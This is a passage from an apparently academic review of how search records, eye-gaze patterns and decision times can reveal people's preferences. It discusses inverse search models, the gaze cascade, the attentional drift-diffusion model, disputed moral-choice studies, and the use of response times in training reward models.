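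For example, suppose a person can choose between two identical options, each of which pays 100 with probability 0.5 and costs 5 to inspect. One inspection in eleven proves that the option pays 100, and the others lower the person's estimate of its value from 50 to 45. The reservation value of each option is then also 45. After a disappointing first inspection, the person can take an option with an expected value of 45, so they are indifferent between stopping and inspecting the other one. They could inspect either option first, and after a disappointing result they could inspect the other always, never, or some of the time. All of these patterns are optimal for the same preferences.

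Some search patterns remain impossible however much or little the pages reveal. In this example, nobody with a search cost of 5 would inspect both options more than about 91 percent of the time. If we saw someone inspect both 95 percent of the time, we could conclude that their search cost was at most about 2.6. The search record therefore narrows down what the person is like to a range of possibilities. Sato and Shirakawa recommend reporting such ranges because most existing estimates assume that shoppers learn everything about a product when they inspect it, and those estimates are highly sensitive to that assumption.

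Knowing the final choice as well doesn't solve the problem. Under a symmetry condition on the options, Sato and Shirakawa prove the same results for search and choice together. The problem is probably smaller on an information board, where the researcher knows exactly what each cell contained, than on a shopping site, where the researcher doesn't know what a visitor learned from a page of reviews.

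### Working backwards from behaviour

To infer preferences from a whole trace, an AI system needs a model of how people's preferences affect what they look at. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose a general method, developed for robots, that treats any behaviour as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed them. For instance, someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot should infer that they preferred stopping it to whatever it was about to do.

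The recipe has two ingredients. One is the set of options the person was choosing from. The other is a "grounding function", written ψ, which translates each option into an outcome. The probability that the person picks option *c* is then

P(*c*) = exp(β × *r*(ψ(*c*))) / sum of exp(β × *r*(ψ(*c′*))) over all options *c′*

where *r* is the reward, a number for how much the person wants an outcome, and β describes how reliably they pick the best option. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is very large they almost never make a mistake.

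Jeon and colleagues do not apply the recipe to information search, but it fits. The traveller can open the layover cell or leave it closed, and the outcome of opening it is the booking they would then make, minus the effort of looking. Suppose β is 1 when we measure reward in dollars, and the effort is worth 85 cents. A traveller who gains nothing from looking then opens the cell with probability 0.30, and one who gains $3.05 opens it with probability 0.90, as in the Bayesian example. But we would get the same probabilities if β were 0.5, the effort $1.70 and the gain $6.10. We therefore can't tell from how often a person opens the cell whether they are consistent and have a mild preference or are erratic and have a strong one.

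The recipe is attractive partly because it puts different kinds of evidence on one scale. Jeon and colleagues apply it to written instructions as well as choices, and combine several observations by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. A booking agent could in principle combine past bookings, an instruction and a trace this way. Multiplying is valid only if the observations are independent once we know what the person wants. The traveller in the first trace opened A's layover twice. If we treated the two looks as independent, the second would raise the probability that they care about layovers from 0.75 to 0.9, but they may have looked again only because they forgot the number.

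Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer may be wrong about the implicit set of options a person is choosing from, as when the traveller doesn't know that a cell exists. They also warn that a robot with a wrong model of people could infer what they want less accurately than a designer could have specified it by hand. One possible error is to assume that looking only reflects preferences, since in the attentional drift-diffusion model looking at an option also makes people more likely to choose it.

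Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020), in *Inverse Active Sensing*, developed a method specifically for information search. Their main example is a doctor who orders tests one at a time. The doctor has to decide which test to order, when to stop and what to diagnose, and the patient may develop complications before the diagnosis is ready. Jarrett and van der Schaar describe the doctor's priorities as weights in a sum of three losses:

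loss = penalty for a wrong diagnosis + penalty for missing the deadline + weighted cost of the tests

The penalties can differ between diseases, since a doctor may care more about missing a lethal condition than a mild one. For any set of weights, an algorithm calculates the best testing strategy. The method allows for some random deviation from that strategy, using the same kind of exponential formula as Jeon and colleagues, and applies Bayes' rule to find the weights that best explain which tests the doctor ordered and when the doctor stopped testing.

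Jarrett and van der Schaar tested the method on simulated doctors. In one experiment, they generated 300 cases of testing before surgery, with a weight of 0.75 on missing a condition that could complicate the operation and 0.25 on a false alarm. The weights that the method rated most probable matched these. In another experiment, the method detected a hospital that secretly favoured one of two tests for the same disease. These results show that the method can recover priorities when doctors behave as the model assumes, but they don't show that real doctors behave that way. The researchers don't claim that real doctors do, and they interpret the weights as what a doctor effectively prioritises, whatever the doctor's actual reasoning.

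The method also requires a lot of background knowledge. The observer must know or estimate how common each disease is, how accurate each test is and how risky it is to wait, and must assume that test results are independent of one another among patients with the same disease. A hospital might have these figures. A booking site would need to know, among other things, what the traveller expected to find in each cell before opening it, which interface telemetry doesn't record.

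### Testing the assumptions about search

Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean assume little about how people search, and work out which behaviour would prove those assumptions wrong. In *Economic Insights from "Neuroeconomic" Data* (Caplin and Dean, 2008), they point out that any record of final choices is consistent with a person searching for a while and then taking the best option found, since that person may have overlooked the rest. They therefore propose recording, at each moment of the search, which option the person would choose if they had to stop then.

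In Caplin and Dean's basic model, a person examines more and more options and always favours the best one so far, according to a fixed ranking. Every switch therefore reveals a preference. If the traveller switches from A to B, they prefer B to A. *Enhanced Choice Experiments* (Caplin and Dean, 2010) states that the model fits exactly when the preferences revealed by all the switches do not form a circle, as they would if someone switched from *x* to *y* and back to *x*.

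A second version adds a stopping rule, under which the person stops at the first option that is good enough and examines every option if none is. This allows conclusions about options the person never favoured. Suppose the traveller once moved on from B to another flight, so B wasn't good enough to end the search. If they later settle for B on a page that also lists C, they must have examined C and liked it less.

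Caplin and Dean describe an experiment they ran with Daniel Martin that tested both versions. Participants chose among amounts of money written as sums, such as seven plus three minus two. They could change their selection at any time during a two-minute round, and the computer recorded it at a random moment, so they had a reason to keep their current favourite selected throughout.

The vast majority of switches were to larger amounts, as the basic model requires. Many people stopped once they found an amount that was good enough, though that threshold changed with the number of options and the difficulty of the sums. People who read from top to bottom missed good options far down the list, and those who started with the easy sums missed good ones that were hard to work out. When the researchers repeated the experiment and recorded only final choices, they could infer little about why people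 made mistakes.

This is good evidence that a record of the search can help explain errors that choices alone can't explain. It is weaker evidence that such records reveal unknown tastes, because the researchers knew from the start that everyone preferred more money. The participants also reported their current favourite, which an ordinary trace doesn't contain. The nearest equivalent on a shopping site might be a basket in which the shopper replaces one item with another. The models also treat each option as either examined or not, but the traveller in the first trace saw only C's price.

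When attention leaves no visible record, economists turn to the data that Caplin favours, which combine people's choices with the facts at the time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives a set of inequalities that hold exactly when such data fit someone who weighs the benefit of information against its cost. Roughly, the inequalities require that no other action would have served the person better given what they had learned, and that they couldn't have gained by swapping the attention they paid between one decision and another. The inequalities yield a range of possible preferences and information costs.

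Observing something that changes only the preferences or only the costs helps narrow the range. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) uses one measured factor that affects how good an option is and another that affects how costly information is. On a booking page, these might be the fare and the number of clicks it takes to see the layover. A website could vary the number of clicks on purpose, which makes this one of the more practical ways to separate preference from effort.

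### The objection that only choices count

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, reject using such evidence in economics altogether. They argue that economic models are about choices, so other kinds of data can neither confirm nor refute them. In their view, economists can test models that predict different choices by observing choices, and have no reason to care which model is true when the predictions are the same. Schipper (2010), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, quotes their view that once a theory's testable implications are clear, "the non-choice evidence that motivated a novel theory becomes irrelevant".

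Camerer, in *The case for mindful economics*, replies that the first argument merely defines economics in a way that excludes the evidence. He adds that past choices are a poor guide to demand for a genuinely new product. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that no science has a fixed list of acceptable evidence, and that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse a theory's evidence with its subject. Archaeologists, for example, use pots as evidence for theories about how people lived. Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, argues that evidence from psychology and neuroscience can contribute something, though people often overstate how much.

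Caplin and Dean accept part of the objection. They agree that researchers who collect new kinds of data must explain what the data are for and build models that give the data a precise role. They answer that search can explain behaviour that otherwise looks like changing preferences. A person with fixed tastes may choose differently from one day to the next, or favour whatever is at the top of the screen, because of the order in which they search.

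Whether a traveller saw the layover also matters for predicting choices. The traveller who booked A without seeing its layover and one who saw and accepted it may choose differently once the page displays layovers in large type. Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that economists should wait and observe choices on the new page. That would work, but a record of what each traveller viewed might help economists predict those choices before anyone redesigns the page.

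The objection is also weaker against search records than against brain scans, which were the main subject of the debate. A person chooses to open a cell, which takes a little effort, and the models in this section treat that choice much like a purchase. Gul and Pesendorfer's standard, that a trace should improve forecasts of what people choose later, is reasonable when the aim is prediction.

Their standard is harder to accept when the aim is to serve someone well. As Schipper quotes them, they define a person's welfare by what the person chooses. Schipper objects that any machine that made the same choices would then have welfare too, so economists must already rely on other facts about whose choices they are studying. The definition has a more practical problem for a booking agent, because it makes A the better flight even for the traveller who never saw the layover. If a trace showed that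 the traveller never opened the layover cell, the agent would have a reason to ask them before booking A again.

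## Does looking reflect preference or create it?

The methods in the last section infer preferences from looking, which assumes that the preferences came first. But looking at an option may also make a person more likely to choose it. A long look and a matching choice could then both result from something unrelated to taste, such as the option's position on the page. The traveller spent 5.1 seconds on flight A and 3.7 on flight B. If the site had printed A's row in bold, the bold type might explain some of the extra 1.4 seconds, and the extra attention might lead some travellers to book A.

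### The gaze cascade

Shimojo, Simion and colleagues (2003), in *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference*, showed people pairs of faces and asked them to look for as long as they liked, then press a key to choose the more attractive one. The researchers lined up all the trials at the key press and calculated, for each moment before it, how often people were looking at the face they went on to choose. More than a second before the key press, the figure was about 50 percent. It then rose steadily, reaching 83 percent in trials where the two faces were similarly attractive. The researchers called this rise the gaze cascade.

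The rise was smaller when one face was clearly more attractive, or when people chose the rounder or the less attractive face. It was largest for unfamiliar abstract shapes. In *Orienting and Preference*, the thesis that contains the study, Simion (2005) also had people view the faces through a small window that followed their gaze. With this window, decisions took about 35 seconds, and the bias began 7.5 seconds before the decision. A 2026 experiment also found the cascade with AI-generated images.

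Shimojo and colleagues explain the cascade as a feedback loop in which people look longer at what they like and come to like it more because they are looking. Wedel and colleagues suggest more simply that people may already have decided and just be checking their choice before they act. Pleskac, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option's Value*, compare gaze to reaching for an item on a shelf. People's hands move towards the item just before they take it, but nobody thinks that the reach created the preference. The weaker bias in the roundness task is some evidence against the checking explanation, since people could check their choice in that task too. But a rise in gaze towards the chosen face can't by itself show whether the looking or the preference came first.

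The researchers therefore also controlled how long people looked. Two faces with similar ratings alternated on the screen, one for 900 milliseconds at a time and the other for 300.

| Procedure | Chose the face shown longer |
|---|---|
| Eyes follow faces left and right, 2 repetitions | 51.2% |
| The same, 6 repetitions | 59.0% |
| The same, 12 repetitions | 59.2% |
| Eyes follow faces up and down, 6 repetitions | 60.2% |
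| Eyes stay still, both faces appear in the centre | 45.8% |
| Eyes stay still, faces appear to the left and right | 49.8% |
| Eyes follow faces, but the task is to choose the rounder one | 51.8% |

Only the three results near 60 percent differed significantly from chance. Shimojo and colleagues conclude that moving the eyes to a face affects preference, beyond the effect of seeing it for longer. That conclusion rests on control groups of ten people each, which the researchers compared with chance and not directly with the main groups.

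### The attentional drift-diffusion model

Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, turned the idea that looking affects choice into an equation. Their starting point was the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence for one option over another accumulates until it reaches a boundary and triggers a choice. They let the evidence depend on where the person is looking. Let *V* be the evidence in favour of the left-hand item. It starts at zero and changes every millisecond:

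looking left: *V*(*t*) = *V*(*t* − 1) + *d* × (*r*_left − θ × *r*_right) + noise

looking right: *V*(*t*) = *V*(*t* − 1) − *d* × (*r*_right − θ × *r*_left) + noise

The person chooses the left item if *V* reaches +1 and the right item if it reaches −1. *r* is how much the person likes an item, *d* sets how fast *V* changes, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The discount θ is the weight given to the item the person is not looking at. If θ is 1, both items count fully and looking makes no difference. If θ is 0, an item counts only while the person is looking at it.

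Krajbich and colleagues tested the model on 39 Caltech students who had not eaten for three hours. The students first rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10. Each then made 100 choices between pairs of snacks they had rated zero or higher, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Afterwards they ate the snack they had chosen in one randomly selected trial. The researchers fitted the model to the even-numbered trials and checked its predictions on the odd-numbered ones.

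The best fit was *d* = 0.0002 per millisecond, σ = 0.02 and θ = 0.3, so the unattended snack counted for about a third of its value. Versions with θ fixed at 0 or 1 fitted significantly worse. When the researchers fitted the model to each student separately, θ averaged 0.52 and was below 1 for 35 of the 39. The discount is therefore well supported, but its size is less certain.

The model made several predictions that the odd-numbered trials largely confirmed:

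- People usually chose the item they looked at last, unless it was much worse than the other.
- The last fixation was shorter than the ones in the middle, because reaching a boundary cuts it off.
- Between pairs with the same difference in ratings, people more often chose the item they had looked at for longer.
- People who tended to look left first also tended to choose the left item, with a correlation of 0.38.

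The model also predicts that the longer someone has looked at A, the longer they must look at B before choosing B. The evidence for this was weaker, with one of two tests not reaching statistical significance.

Krajbich and colleagues had some reason to think that looking influenced choice. People looked first at the better-rated snack only about half the time, and the length of the middle fixations did not depend significantly on the rating of the snack in view. They also simulated a rival model in which evidence for an item makes people look at it longer, but looking has no effect on the evidence. This model could reproduce the link between looking time and choice, but only by generating more fixations than people made.

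They still warn that their data alone can't establish cause. One reason is that a rating is an imperfect measure of what someone wants a few minutes later. A student who rated crisps and chocolate equally might fancy crisps when the pair appears, and so look at them for longer and choose them. In the data, this would look like an effect of gaze on choice.

### Equal liking and unequal looking

Suppose someone rates crisps and chocolate at 5 points each. While they look at the crisps, the evidence moves towards the crisps by 0.0002 × (5 − 0.3 × 5) = 0.0007 per millisecond on average. While they look at the chocolate, it moves back at the same speed. If they divide their time equally, the movements cancel out and they choose each snack half the time.

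Now suppose a brighter packet draws 60 percent of their looking time to the crisps. If their eyes switch quickly, we can replace the two speeds with their average. The probability of choosing the crisps is then

P(crisps) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*D*))

*D* = [*s* + θ(1 − *s*)] × *r*_crisps − [(1 − *s*) + θ*s*] × *r*_chocolate

where *s* is the share of looking time on the crisps. (In general *D* is multiplied by 2*d*/σ², but with the fitted values that happens to equal 1.) For *s* = 0.6, *D* is 0.72 × 5 − 0.58 × 5 = 0.7, and the person chooses the crisps 67 percent of the time. With equal looking, the crisps would need a lead of about 1.1 rating points to do as well.

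The effect depends on how much the person likes the snacks. If both are worth 1 point, the same imbalance raises the probability to only 53 percent. If both are worth −5, it lowers the probability to 33 percent, because looking at something unpleasant makes its faults more noticeable.

### Experiments that control attention

Armel and Rangel had already tested these predictions with another colleague in 2008, using a procedure based on Shimojo's. People saw pictures of two closely matched snacks alternate six times, one shown for 900 milliseconds and the other for 300, and then chose between them. Longer display raised the probability of choosing a snack by 7 percentage points, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In a second experiment, people rated foods such as Spam and baby food, and the researchers strongly encouraged them to eat three spoonfuls of whatever they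 chose. Longer display raised the probability by 11 points for foods they did not dislike and lowered it by 7 points for foods they disliked. The increase was 10 points for art posters, which were mailed to people.

The reversal for disliked food is valuable evidence against two other explanations, that people grew fond of whatever they saw most or that they guessed they were supposed to pick it. Either should have made the effect positive for Spam too. But in both food experiments the effect was also strong for foods people felt neutral about, where the model predicts almost none. The model may therefore predict the direction of the effect correctly but use the wrong formula for its size.

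Attention might also work by making an option easier to see, without making it seem more valuable. Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, found that directing attention biases purely visual judgments too. Pleskac and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with two tasks that looked identical. Two circles of flickering dots represented ponds with fish coming to the surface. Some participants chose a pond to fish in and earned whatever surfaced at the next instant, while others judged which pond had more fish on average. Before some trials, a red dot flashed on one side for 67 milliseconds to draw attention there. Attention affected choices more in the fishing task than in the judgment task, so at least some of the effect seems to involve value.

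The brain-imaging study *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* supports the same conclusion. Looking longer at an option was associated with stronger signals of accumulated value in a brain region involved in preparing actions.

The effect also depends on what else is visible. In *Peripheral Visual Information Halves Attentional Choice Biases*, Eum, Dolbier and Rangel had 50 adults choose between foods on two marked shelves. In one condition both foods stayed visible, and in the other each appeared only while the person looked at its shelf. Hiding the other food made the bias twice as strong, according to Caltech. An information board hides every cell except the open one, so looking may influence choices more there than on an ordinary web page.

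### The dispute over moral choices

Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, claimed that where people look influences even their moral judgments. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable", then saw two answers, "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". A computer secretly picked one answer as the target. Once the participant had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other answer for at least 250, the program removed both and asked for a decision. The experiment manipulated only the timing of the choice. Twenty participants chose the target 58.2 percent of the time, and 21 others did so 55.4 percent of the time in a repeat experiment.

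Newell and Le Pelley argued in 2018 that the way the researchers selected trials could produce this result. If a participant had not looked at both answers for long enough within three seconds, the question appeared anyway, and the main analysis left that trial out. A participant might already have decided and look mostly at the answer they favour. When the computer picks that answer as the target, it interrupts them and they choose it. When it picks the other answer, they never look at that answer for long enough, so the trial times out and is excluded. In the remaining trials, this participant always chooses the target, even though the interruption did not influence their choice.

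When Newell and Le Pelley ran their own version and counted every trial, the effect on moral judgments disappeared, though an effect on certain perceptual judgments remained. Pärnamets and colleagues had reported that their result held when they did the same. Falandays and Spivey (2020) tried to resolve this conflict in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*. (Spivey had worked on the original study.) They suspected that participants in the failed replication held firmer opinions, so they selected 36 moral questions on which a pilot group had split roughly evenly.

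The 56 students chose the target in 62.7 percent of the trials that did not time out, but in only 20.2 percent of those that did. Across all the moral trials, they chose it 52.3 percent of the time. This was significantly above chance in a simple test, but not in an analysis that allowed for differences between people and questions. Most of the apparent effect therefore came from discarding the trials that timed out. With those trials included, the effect is about two percentage points.

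Ghaffari and Fiedler's *The power of attention* (2018) reports an interruption study with 116 people that had the same selection problem, and a second study designed to avoid it. The second study showed 100 people the options of moral and social choices one at a time, in sequences copied from the eye movements of earlier participants who had looked freely. The participants had no control over the sequence, so their preferences could not have shaped it. They still tended to choose the option they saw last. But the imposed sequence explained at most 11.3 percent of the link between attention and choice, and changed choices by 1.19 percent overall. Ghaffari and Fiedler attribute the rest of the link to people looking at what they already preferred.

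Drawing people's attention to a new fact is a different kind of influence from showing them the same snack for another 600 milliseconds. In a 2025 paper, Civai, Capraro and Polonio studied how people respond to unfair behaviour. People who had information that suited their preference, such as the offender's payoff, changed their behaviour when they also saw the victim's payoff. The added information may have given them a new reason to choose differently.

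### Looking as efficient sampling

The attentional drift-diffusion model does not explain why people look where they do. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* (Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths, 2021) assumes that people are unsure how much they would enjoy each option and that every moment of looking gives them a noisy estimate. It then calculates approximately where a person should look to choose well without wasting time, and finds that they should look at options whose estimated value is both high and uncertain. Another look isn't worth the time if an option is clearly bad or if the person already knows its value precisely. This policy accounts reasonably well for where people look and what they choose, with either two or three options.

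The same reasoning can explain why looking affects choice without any bias towards the item in view. Suppose someone expects a typical snack to be worth 3 points, and the crisps and the chocolate are in fact worth 5 each. They form an estimate by averaging their expectation with each impression they get from looking. After three impressions of the crisps and one of the chocolate, the estimates are on average

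crisps: (3 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 4 = 4.5

chocolate: (3 + 5) / 2 = 4

They will tend to choose the crisps, because they have had more chance to discover how good the crisps are. If both snacks were worth −5, they would estimate −3 for the one they had looked at more and −1 for the other, so they would tend to avoid the first. The same reversal appeared with Spam and baby food. *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice* also tries to explain the effect of looking by what people don't yet know.

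In *Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior* (2021), Jang, Sharma and Drugowitsch worked out the best policy for someone whose evidence depends on where they direct their attention. When they simulated the snack experiment, the policy reproduced the main patterns in people's choices, and decisions became faster as the difference in value grew. But human decision times fell roughly in a straight line, while the simulated times followed a curve.

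In these accounts, preferences affect where people look, and where they look affects what they choose. *Visual fixation patterns during economic choice reflect covert valuation processes* found both effects in animals. The animals quickly valued an option before looking directly at it, and this valuation guided their eye movements. They were then more likely to choose the option they looked at than its value alone would predict. The sampling accounts also make long looks harder to interpret, since someone may look at an option for a long time because they like it or because they can't tell whether they do.

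### How large each effect is

*A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (Bhatnagar and Orquin, 2022) combined the experiments that manipulated attention in choices between two options. If attention had no effect, people would choose the option the manipulation favoured 50 percent of the time.

| What the experimenters controlled | Chose the favoured option | 95% confidence interval |
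|---|---|---|
| Total viewing time | 54.1% | 52.3 to 56.0% |
| Which option people saw last | 53.2% | 51.8 to 54.7% |
| Which option people saw first | 50.7% | 49.7 to 51.6% |

Correcting for a small publication bias lowers these figures slightly. If some of the experiments in the middle row discarded trials as Pärnamets and colleagues did, that row's figure could also be too high. Viewing time probably does affect choices, but it changes about four in a hundred. Researchers usually pair options that people like about equally, so the effect would probably be smaller when one option is much better than the other.

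Four points is far less than the attentional drift-diffusion model leads us to expect. By the formula above, someone who looks three times as long at one of two snacks worth 5 points each should choose it about 85 percent of the time. The face and food experiments displayed one item three times as long as the other, and people chose it about 60 percent of the time at most, even though the experiments hid the other item, which should have strengthened the effect. One likely explanation is that people pay less attention to a display they don't control than to something they chose to look at. The other is that in free viewing, part of what the model counts as an effect of looking is an effect of momentary preference on gaze.

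Researchers have no equally clean estimate of how strongly preference directs gaze. Ghaffari and Fiedler's result implies that this effect accounts for almost nine tenths of the link between attention and choice, but they studied moral and social decisions, and the share may differ for snacks or flights. The design of the display also affects where people look. In *The Visual Environment and Attention in Decision Making* (2021), Orquin, Lahm and Stojić combined 122 estimates from eye-tracking studies of decisions. They found that visual factors such as position, size and how much an option stands out influenced gaze at least as much as preferences and other cognitive factors did.

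### Correcting for the effect of gaze

An observer who wants to infer value from a choice therefore has to allow for how looking affected it. Suppose a record shows that someone chose crisps over chocolate 67 percent of the time and spent 60 percent of their looking time on the crisps. Assume that the two snacks are worth 5 points on average. We can then put the observed choices into the formula and solve for the difference in liking:

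| Assumed discount θ | Inferred lead of crisps over chocolate |
|---|---|
| 1 (looking has no effect) | 0.7 points |
| 0.52 (average of the individual fits) | 0.3 points |
| 0.3 (fit to the whole group) | 0 |
| 0 (the other snack counts for nothing) | −0.6 points |

The same record can mean that the person prefers crisps, has no preference or prefers chocolate, depending on a number that the record doesn't contain. An observer can also overcorrect. If the person looked longer at the crisps because they wanted them, attributing the extra looking to the packet subtracts part of the preference that the observer is trying to measure.

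The reverse inference, from gaze to value, has the same problem, and combining gaze with choices does not remove it. In the method Jeon and colleagues propose, a booking agent would multiply the evidence from dwell time by the evidence from the booking. If bold type caused the long look and the look contributed to the booking, the agent would count the effect of the bold type twice as evidence of what the traveller likes.

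A booking site could estimate the effect of looking on preference by listing flights in random order, because the order changes what people look at but not what they liked beforehand. The estimate would be imperfect if travellers took the top position as a recommendation, since the order could then affect bookings even among people who looked at every flight for equally long.

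## What does decision time say about how strong a preference is?

Decision time is the easiest trace to record, and it has the most developed mathematical theory. The basic idea is that close decisions take longer. Two travellers might both book flight B, but one who hates long layovers will reject flight A as soon as they see the four hours, while one who barely minds them may spend a while weighing the wait against the $80 saving.

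### Choices and times in the drift-diffusion model

The standard drift-diffusion model, unlike the attentional version, ignores where the person is looking. The evidence moves at an average speed *v*, called the drift, which equals the difference in value between the two options, plus random noise with a variance of 1 per unit of time. The person chooses the first option if the evidence reaches +*a* and the second if it reaches −*a*. If we score the first choice as +1 and the second as −1, the averages are, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) state in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*,

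P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*av*))

mean choice = tanh(*av*)

mean time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*)

mean choice / mean time = *v*/*a*

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. When *v* is zero, the mean time is *a*². A more cautious person has a higher boundary *a*, so they wait for more evidence and choose more slowly and more consistently.

The first formula is also the Bradley–Terry model, which developers commonly use to train reward models from choices alone. It has trouble with strong preferences, as the case *a* = 1 shows:

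| Drift | Chooses the preferred option | Mean time | Information per answer, choices only | Information per answer, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (no preference) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

The last two columns give the precision that each answer adds to an estimate of the drift when the sample is large. They follow from formulas in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025).

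It is hard to distinguish a drift of 2 from a drift of 3 using choices alone. If two people with these drifts each answered the same question 25 times, the first would have a 64 percent chance of choosing their preferred option every time, and the second a 94 percent chance. But the first person would take almost 50 percent longer to answer on average. Without decision times, we would need about 34 times as many answers to estimate a drift of 3 equally well, and about seven times as many for a drift of 2. For a drift of zero, decision times don't improve the estimate.

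A single decision time is weak evidence of how strong a preference is, though. The decision times of someone with a drift of 2 have a standard deviation of 0.32, so many of them are shorter than the average for someone with a drift of 3.

The ratio of choice to time also mixes preference with caution. Someone with a drift of 3 and a boundary of 1.5 takes 0.50 units of time on average and has a ratio of 2, the same as someone with a drift of 2 and a boundary of 1. Differences in caution can therefore mislead us about which of two people cares more. The ratio can still rank one person's options if their caution stays constant, because dividing every value by the same number leaves the order unchanged.

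Recorded times also include the time spent taking in the options and pressing the button. If this adds 0.3 units to every recorded time, the ratios for drifts of 2 and 3 fall to about 1.2 and 1.6. The two preferences are still ranked correctly, but the stronger one looks 28 percent stronger instead of 50 percent.

### Evidence from people's choices

In *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times* (2008), Chabris, Laibson and colleagues asked people to choose between some money now and a different amount after a delay. People should take longest when the two offers are worth about the same to them, so the slowest choices show how much a delay reduces the value of money. The researchers estimated this discount rate separately from the choices and from the times alone, and got nearly identical results. This is good evidence that decision times reflect preferences, but it also suggests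 that the times would have added little for someone who already had the choices in that task.

Decision times should add more to what choices reveal when everyone chooses the same option. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, asked whether the link between time and preference is strong enough to compare people, given everything else that affects how fast they respond. They could rank people by their times even when all of them had picked the same option, and this ranking helped predict their choices in other problems. Times also helped predict who would reverse their choice when they saw the same problem again.

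Decision times are also used to interpret inconsistent choices. Suppose a traveller's taste changes with their mood. On 60 percent of days they like A more than B by 1 point, and on the other days they like B more by 3 points. They will choose A more often, although on average they like B more by 0.6 points. Economists usually exclude such cases by assuming that the random variation in taste has a particular shape, but choices alone cannot confirm this assumption.

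In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) prove that decision times can replace that assumption, as long as people decide faster when they feel more strongly at that moment. The observer counts how often the person chose each option within one second, within two seconds and so on. If A is ahead at every cutoff, the person likes A more on average, whatever the shape of the variation. The moody traveller's fastest choices are all for B, so A is behind at the early cutoffs, and the observer can't conclude from the 60 percent that the traveller prefers A.

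Data from a standard drift-diffusion model always pass this test for the option with the higher value. *Time Will Tell* shows that if the variation is symmetric, decision times can also reveal preferences between options that the person never compared directly. These results depend on the assumption that people decide faster when their preference is stronger.

### Estimating preferences from choices and times

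The formulas so far require many answers to the same question, but a program learning someone's tastes usually asks about different options. Li and colleagues therefore assume that an option's value is a weighted sum of its features. For each pair of options, they divide the average choice by the average time, then use linear regression to find the weights that best fit these ratios across all pairs.

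Li and colleagues applied this method to a bandit problem, in which a program decides which question to ask next and must recommend the best option before its time runs out. They used three datasets of real people's choices and decision times, one of which involved gambles over food. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant and then simulated new answers and times from it. In all three datasets, the program was less likely to recommend the wrong option when it used the times than when it used a logistic regression on choices alone. In separate tests on artificial problems, the advantage was largest for strong preferences, and the times neither helped nor hurt much for weak ones. Since every simulated answer came from a drift-diffusion model, these results show that the method uses the information efficiently if people behave according to the model.

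Training a reward model is harder, because developers often get only one answer per comparison and so have no average time to divide by. Sawarni and colleagues use two steps. They first estimate a rough reward difference *r*₀ for each comparison from the choices, and predict the mean time *t* for that comparison. They then find the final reward difference *r* that minimises the average of

(*Y* − *T* × *r*₀ − *t* × (*r* − *r*₀))²

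where *Y* is the choice (+1 or −1), *T* is the recorded time, and the boundary is 1. The predicted time *t* is multiplied only by the correction to the rough estimate. If the rough estimate is nearly right, an error in the predicted time therefore has little effect. Sawarni and colleagues prove that when rewards are weighted sums of features, the error from choices alone can grow exponentially with the strength of the preferences, while the error of their method grows much more slowly.

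All their times were simulated. In one test, they generated 2,000 comparisons from an artificial reward function and varied how cautious the simulated people were:

| Boundary | Squared error, choices only | Squared error, with times | Loss from wrong picks, choices only | Loss from wrong picks, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 9.3 | 0.298 | 0.254 |
| 2.5 | 20.2 | 10.1 | 0.376 | 0.309 |

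Using decision times cut the squared error by 29 to 50 percent, but the loss from picking the worse option fell by only 15 to 18 percent. A simpler method without the correction step reduced that loss almost as much. Sawarni and colleagues also used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 AI-generated images with prompts. They simulated both the choices and the decision times from an existing reward model's scores. Their method again had lower error than using choices alone.

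*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) extends this kind of estimation to models other than drift-diffusion. This is useful because nobody knows exactly which model describes how a person compares two long texts.

### A test with annotators' recorded times

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, make a weaker assumption. They assume only that, among similar comparisons, the faster ones reflect stronger preferences. Suppose an annotator compares two pairs of chatbot answers of similar length, and decides the first in 12 seconds and the second in 30. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one in each pair. Training then increases

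exp(*s*₁) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + 1) × exp(*s*₂) / (exp(*s*₂) + 1)

This pushes both differences above zero, so that the preferred answers score higher, and pushes *s*₁ above *s*₂. If the group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

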